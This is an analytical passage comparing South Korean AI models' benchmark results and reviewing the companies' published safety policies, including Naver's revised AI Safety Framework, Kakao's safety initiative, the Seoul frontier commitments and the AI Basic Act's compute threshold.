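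Upstage compared Solar Open 2 mainly with open-weight models of similar size. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) reports that the model had the top score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but weaker results in software engineering. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Solar Open 2 scored 70.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.8. On a hard version of Terminal Bench, Solar Open 2 scored 28.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 41.7.

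Solar Open 2 had the highest average on nine Korean-language tests, 85.4 against 84.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Upstage made three of those tests. Without them, the averages are 83.9 and 83.6, which narrows Solar's lead from 0.5 to 0.3 points. Solar also beat the two closed models in the comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but these are small, fast models, so the result doesn't show that Solar matches Anthropic's or OpenAI's best.

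Ko-GDPval, one of Upstage's own tests, consists of 170 Korean office tasks from 58 occupations, such as preparing a report for a financial regulator. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has more than six times as many parameters. The previous Solar model scored 3.4. Upstage trained the new model on office-work scenarios, so the higher score is good evidence of progress on such tasks but weaker evidence about other work.

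SK Telecom and Upstage both report results for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Where their scores for it are nearly the same, the two companies probably used similar set-ups, so the scores for their own models can reasonably be compared.

| Test | What it measures | A.X K2 | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (SK Telecom's results) | DeepSeek V4 Flash (Upstage's results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro | Korean professional exams | 80.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
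| CLIcK | Korean culture and language | 91.6 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 97.1 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 85.6 | 86.3 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 66.0 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 75.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| τ³-Bench, banking | Customer service at a bank | 13.0 | 19.6 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
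| Terminal Bench | Working by typed commands | 36.0 (v2.1) | 28.3 (Hard) | 61.8 (v2.1) | 34.1 (Hard) |

A.X K2 is slightly ahead in Korean and mathematics, and Solar Open 2 is better at following instructions and at the banking task. Their Terminal Bench scores are not comparable because the companies used different versions of the test. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.8 on one version and 34.1 on the other.

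LG's newest results are for K-EXAONE 2.5, which it made by training K-EXAONE 2.0 further. Developers have been able to use the model for free through LG's own platform since November 9. LG compared it with two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software development, K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 59.2, DeepSeek 58.4 and GLM 64.0.

LG's K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on AutomationBench, a test of automating office software, and DeepSeek scored 74.9, according to *LG AI연구원, ‘K-엑사원 2.5’ API 전면 무료 개방* (이, 2026). The article nevertheless says that LG's model beat DeepSeek on this test. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) more accurately calls the two scores similar. Across the four tests in 이's article, LG's model beats DeepSeek on three and trails GLM on three.

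황 also reported LG's statement that its combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. The starting point can't be the average of 70.1 that LG gave for K-EXAONE 2.0 in July, because a 70% rise would take that to about 119 out of 100. LG must have used different tests or combined them differently.

### The same test with different rules

BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. LG reported 78.0 for K-EXAONE 2.5, and SK Telecom reported 9.3 for A.X K2. This roughly eightfold difference is not a reliable measure of how the two models compare at searching.

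SK Telecom allowed at most ten searches per question to save money. The model received text from a search service and could not open pages itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 16.8 under those rules, while its successor, V4.1 Flash, scored 75.8 in LG's test. The newer version may be better, but most of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Neither 이 nor 황 gives LG's search limit. SK Telecom's results can still be compared with each other, and A.X K2 came last of the seven models it tested under the same limit.

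### Whether Naver can be ranked

Naver's models can't be reliably ranked against its rivals' newest ones. Naver did not take part in the August evaluation, and it had not released its planned large model by the end of October. The comparisons above also leave out the model behind AI Tab. In January, LG published a comparison of the project's five original models in which K-EXAONE came first on 10 of 13 benchmarks, but LG made the comparison itself and all five models are now old.

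The best outside evidence is K-BrowseComp, a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Naver, LG, SK Telecom and Kakao with the same search tool and a limit of ten searches per question. Korean speakers wrote the 300 main questions, which each require several steps or clues. In one, the model must identify a poet from a question in a 2018 mock university entrance exam, find the poet's tenth collection and name its thirteenth poem.

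Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which the ministry rejected in January, answered seven of the 300 questions correctly (2.3%). The first K-EXAONE got 10.3% and SK Telecom's older A.X 4.0 got 5.3%. Kakao's Kanana-2-30B has no score because it kept producing malformed search commands and never completed a valid run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 45.7%.

Naver's model scored poorly even for its size. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has about as many parameters, answered ten times as many questions correctly. Lee and colleagues found that HyperCLOVA X usually started with sensible searches but rarely produced a proper answer. One of the authors works at Naver Cloud, so the study is unlikely to be biased against Naver.

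The test measures one demanding skill and does not show how well HyperCLOVA X handles ordinary questions. When four Korean speakers tried 30 of the main questions, with half an hour for each, they solved only one. Scores also depend on the search tool. On a mixed sample of 100 questions, changing the tool cut Gemma's score from 29% to 17% and raised K-EXAONE's from 12% to 15%. The test also leaves out Solar, A.X K2 and Kakao's 155B Kanana model, so it can't show how the five companies rank today.

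## What each company has promised on safety

Of the five companies, only Naver signed an international commitment on the most severe risks of AI, and it is the only one known to have published a policy for handling them. In July 2026 it issued a new version that left out the parts dealing most directly with those risks. Kakao, LG and SK Telecom have focused on more ordinary harms, such as offensive answers and leaks of personal data.

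### What the companies signed in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models.

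The framework must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples and check how close its models are to them. If it can't keep the risk below a threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to explain publicly how and why they change their approach.

The commitments cover only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. HyperCLOVA X probably doesn't qualify, since its published version trailed far behind GPT-5.5 in the only outside test of both. Naver could therefore argue that the commitments don't yet apply to it. It published a framework anyway in June 2024, before the February 2025 deadline.

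Naver and Samsung Electronics are the only Korean companies among the 16 original signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK government last extended the list in February 2025, and none of the four additions (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) is Korean.

Naver, Kakao, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed a broader document a day later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). It commits companies to manage risks, monitor safety incidents and work on ways to identify AI-generated content. It also covers investment, training and access to AI for disadvantaged groups. The signatories "recognize" the frontier commitments, but the pledge contains no thresholds and no promise to stop. Upstage signed neither the frontier commitments nor the pledge.

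### Naver's two frameworks

Naver's first policy was the AI Safety Framework (ASF), which it now calls ASF Beta. The framework divided the risks into loss of control and misuse (NAVER, 2024). Loss of control meant the "severe disempowerment of the human species", a future in which people could no longer influence AI systems. To watch for this, Naver planned to assess frontier AI every three months, and again whenever a system's capabilities had increased sixfold. It allowed the computing used in training to serve as a rough measure of capability.

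This rule set when Naver would look for danger, but ASF Beta named no test for loss of control and no result that would count as dangerous. Computing power is also an imperfect measure, because better data and methods can improve a model without more of it. It is unclear whether the rule ever applied to HyperCLOVA X. Naver sorted AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems and set no review cycle for the hyperscale class, but in the same document it described its own Korean language model as "hyperscale".

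For misuse risks, such as help with biochemical weapons, Naver based deployment on whether a system had a general or special purpose and how much it needed safety measures. It would withhold a general-purpose system with a high need until it had reduced the risk, and would give a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users. For a special-purpose system with a high need, the instruction was "Do not deploy". This was Naver's clearest stopping rule, but it had no measurable standard for a "high" need.

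NAVER (2026) organises ASF 2.0 around services instead. It defines nine kinds of risk by combining three protected groups (users, members of society and the AI service ecosystem) with three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). A shopping agent that bought the wrong thing, for example, would presumably be a risk to economic value for users.

Naver then decides how strict to be based on a service's use and potential for harm. A service is in the "special domain" if it uses high-impact AI, a category defined in South Korea's AI Basic Act that covers areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. If such a service could do serious harm, Naver assesses its impact before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. For a service outside the special domain with a narrow use and little potential for harm, Naver sets suitable safeguards and deals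 with problems after launch.

| | ASF Beta, June 2024 | ASF 2.0, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | AI systems, especially models | AI services |
| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Nine combinations of protected groups and values |
| Timing of reviews | Every three months for frontier AI, and after a sixfold rise in capability | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval or capability trigger |
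| Strictest written outcome | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch and evaluations after it |
| Specialist body | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board of directors | Board of directors |

Naver could act against a catastrophe under ASF 2.0. A weapon built with its AI would fall under one of the nine combinations, threats to the life and physical safety of members of society. Naver also tests whether a service meets its safety standards, so it could presumably hold back one that fails. But the new framework has no loss-of-control category and never requires Naver to refuse a release.

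Naver's main organisational change was to set up the AI Safety Center in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The center advises the teams that build services and is supposed to remain independent of them. Its predecessor, the Future AI Center, had about 100 members and reported directly to the chief executive, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The board already had the final say under ASF Beta.

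### Why Naver changed course

Naver gives three reasons for the change. It is putting AI into many services, and the same model can carry different risks in each. Its services increasingly combine several models, including other companies' models, so testing one model is no longer enough. The AI Basic Act has also changed the legal setting. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, told a forum in Seoul that the task had grown from making one model safe to running safe services for tens of millions of people.

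These are good reasons to add checks on services. An agent that can spend a user's money needs tests that a chatbot doesn't, and Naver reviewed AI Tab under the new process before launch. But the reasons don't explain why Naver dropped the checks on models. Naver publishes the weights of some models, and anyone who downloads one can use it without the safeguards built into Naver's services.

It is unclear whether the older promises still stand. Naver's website still hosts ASF Beta, and the file lists the AI Safety Center as its manager. The center has existed only since March 2026, so somebody must have updated the file after that. But Naver's main page on AI safety presents only ASF 2.0 and offers no download of the older version. Lee calls ASF 2.0 an updated version of the 2024 framework. Naver writes that it based the new list of risks on the misuse risks in ASF Beta, but does not mention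 loss of control in that explanation.

It seems that ASF 2.0 has replaced ASF Beta and that the quarterly reviews and the "do not deploy" rule have lapsed. Naver has neither confirmed nor denied this. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Naver published its reasons for the move to services, but has given none for leaving out the thresholds and stopping rules that the commitments require for frontier models.

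In September 2026 Naver issued an AI Safety Progress Report with examples of ASF 2.0 in use, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reports 110 risks and 10,000 test items, with separate checks for services such as search, shopping and weather. These details are much more concrete than the framework's nine boxes, but they concern the safety of services, not how Naver would respond to a model with dangerous abilities.

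### An outside score for ASF Beta

ASF Beta had already done badly in an outside assessment before Naver revised it. In a 2025 study for the French non-profit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies. Naver came eleventh with 10%. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

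The assessors scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, and even the leaders had omitted things that their competitors had written down.

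The score measures what a company has promised in writing, not whether it keeps those promises, and it gives no credit for good unpublished procedures. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The two-point difference between Naver and Cohere therefore means little. The gap between Naver and the median is more informative, and it is consistent with Naver's framework, which was only a few pages long and left its key terms undefined.

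The study came out seven months before ASF 2.0. By the same criteria, ASF 2.0 would probably lose points for lacking a stopping rule. It might gain some for governance, since the median company scored 0% for having a dedicated risk executive. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revisions without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat. It is similarly hard to tell with Naver's revision.

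### What the other four have published

In December 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Naver was on the list, but Kakao, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were not. The list doesn't cover policies published since then.

Kakao has the most developed public system of the four. Its AI Safety Initiative, which began in 2024, is a cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks. Kakao's head of AI safety presented version 2.0 at a developer conference on October 13, 2026. According to *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도* (박, 2026), in a review the safety team looks for risks in a planned service and advises the developers, who change the service until the remaining risk is acceptable. The company-wide risk management body then has to approve the release.

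This gives Kakao a procedure for stopping a launch, but the company has not published a definition of "acceptable". It admits that not every service can go through the full review, and gives developers guidelines and a checklist to reduce risks earlier.

Version 2.0 divides the risks into three types, five risks and twelve sub-risks, with test scenarios for each. Most of the new work concerns agents, because they can do harm at any step of a task, while for a chatbot it is enough to check what it writes. Kakao wants to detect when an agent exceeds what the user authorised. In October it was still developing these safeguards and promised to put them into services as soon as possible. They matter for Kanana Space, which is meant to transfer money later.

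Kakao has also published some of its safety technology, releasing the weights of three guard models under the name Kanana Safeguard in May 2025. A guard model flags unsafe requests from users or unsafe answers from a chatbot. One of the three looks for harmful content, another for legal problems such as requests for personal data, and the third for instructions designed to trick the chatbot. For its own tests, Kakao uses AssurAI, a large dataset that covers text, images, video and sound, and a smaller dataset based on Korean society and Kakao's services.

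LG AI Research publishes annual reports on AI ethics, which describe how it reviews its research projects for possible harm. Its January 2026 technical report on K-EXAONE also covers safety. LG divided potential harms into four areas (universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivities and future risks), listed 226 specific risks within them, and built a test from these. K-EXAONE did better on the test than open models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Since LG wrote the test and chose the comparison, the result is better evidence of what LG trained the model to avoid than of how safe the model is. The science ministry praised LG's risk management in August without publishing a standard for severe risks.

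SK Telecom has a set of AI principles called T.H.E. AI, which stands for "by Telco, for Humanity, with Ethics". It also gave A.X K2 safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This can make ordinary misuse harder, but people who download the model's published parameters can train it further and weaken its refusals. So for an open model, it matters more which tests the developer runs before release and which results would lead it to withhold the parameters.

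Upstage, which also publishes its models' weights, has no known public policy on severe risks.

In the table, "none found" means we found no public document, so the company may still have an internal rule. "None" means the published policy contains no such rule.

| Company | Published policy | Catastrophic risk | Threshold or stopping rule | Who decides | Published tests or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
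| Naver | ASF 2.0; status of ASF Beta unclear | Named in ASF Beta, not in ASF 2.0 | "Do not deploy" in ASF Beta; none in ASF 2.0 | Board of directors | Korean datasets on bias and sensitive questions; progress report |
| Kakao | AI Safety Initiative 2.0 | None found | Approval before release, but no published threshold found | Company-wide risk management body | Three guard models |
| LG AI Research | Ethics principles and annual reports | "Future risks" among its test areas; no dedicated policy found | None found | None found | Safety results for K-EXAONE |
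| SK Telecom | T.H.E. AI principles | None found | None found | None found | Account of A.X K2's safety training |
| Upstage | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Outside testing could fill some of these gaps. Kakao has an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute to evaluate Kakao's services and technology jointly, and Naver also works with the institute. But the institute had published none of its model results since opening in November 2024. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the institute said in June it would gradually start publishing them.

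### What the AI Basic Act adds

The AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label its output. Those that provide high-impact AI have further duties, including risk management and human oversight.

The Act's strictest safety rules apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set in the decree that implements the Act. The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

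A.X K2 is a useful example because SK Telecom has published the necessary figures. A common estimate multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters and trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens:

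6 × 33 billion × 8.5 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about a sixtieth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out some work, such as the comparisons between tokens in attention. But even if all 512 of SK Telecom's B200 chips had run at their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic for the full 70 days, they would have performed only about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the threshold.

LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is only slightly larger, with 37 billion active parameters, and would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. Naver's planned model of about 500 billion parameters would need 33 trillion tokens even if all its parameters were active, and several times more if it is a mixture of experts. None of these models is therefore likely to come under the Act's computing rule. ASF Beta's sixfold trigger was much more sensitive. A developer applying the trigger from A.X K2's level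 would have carried out two extra reviews before reaching the legal threshold.

Enforcement is also light for now. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so the first are unlikely before late January 2027.
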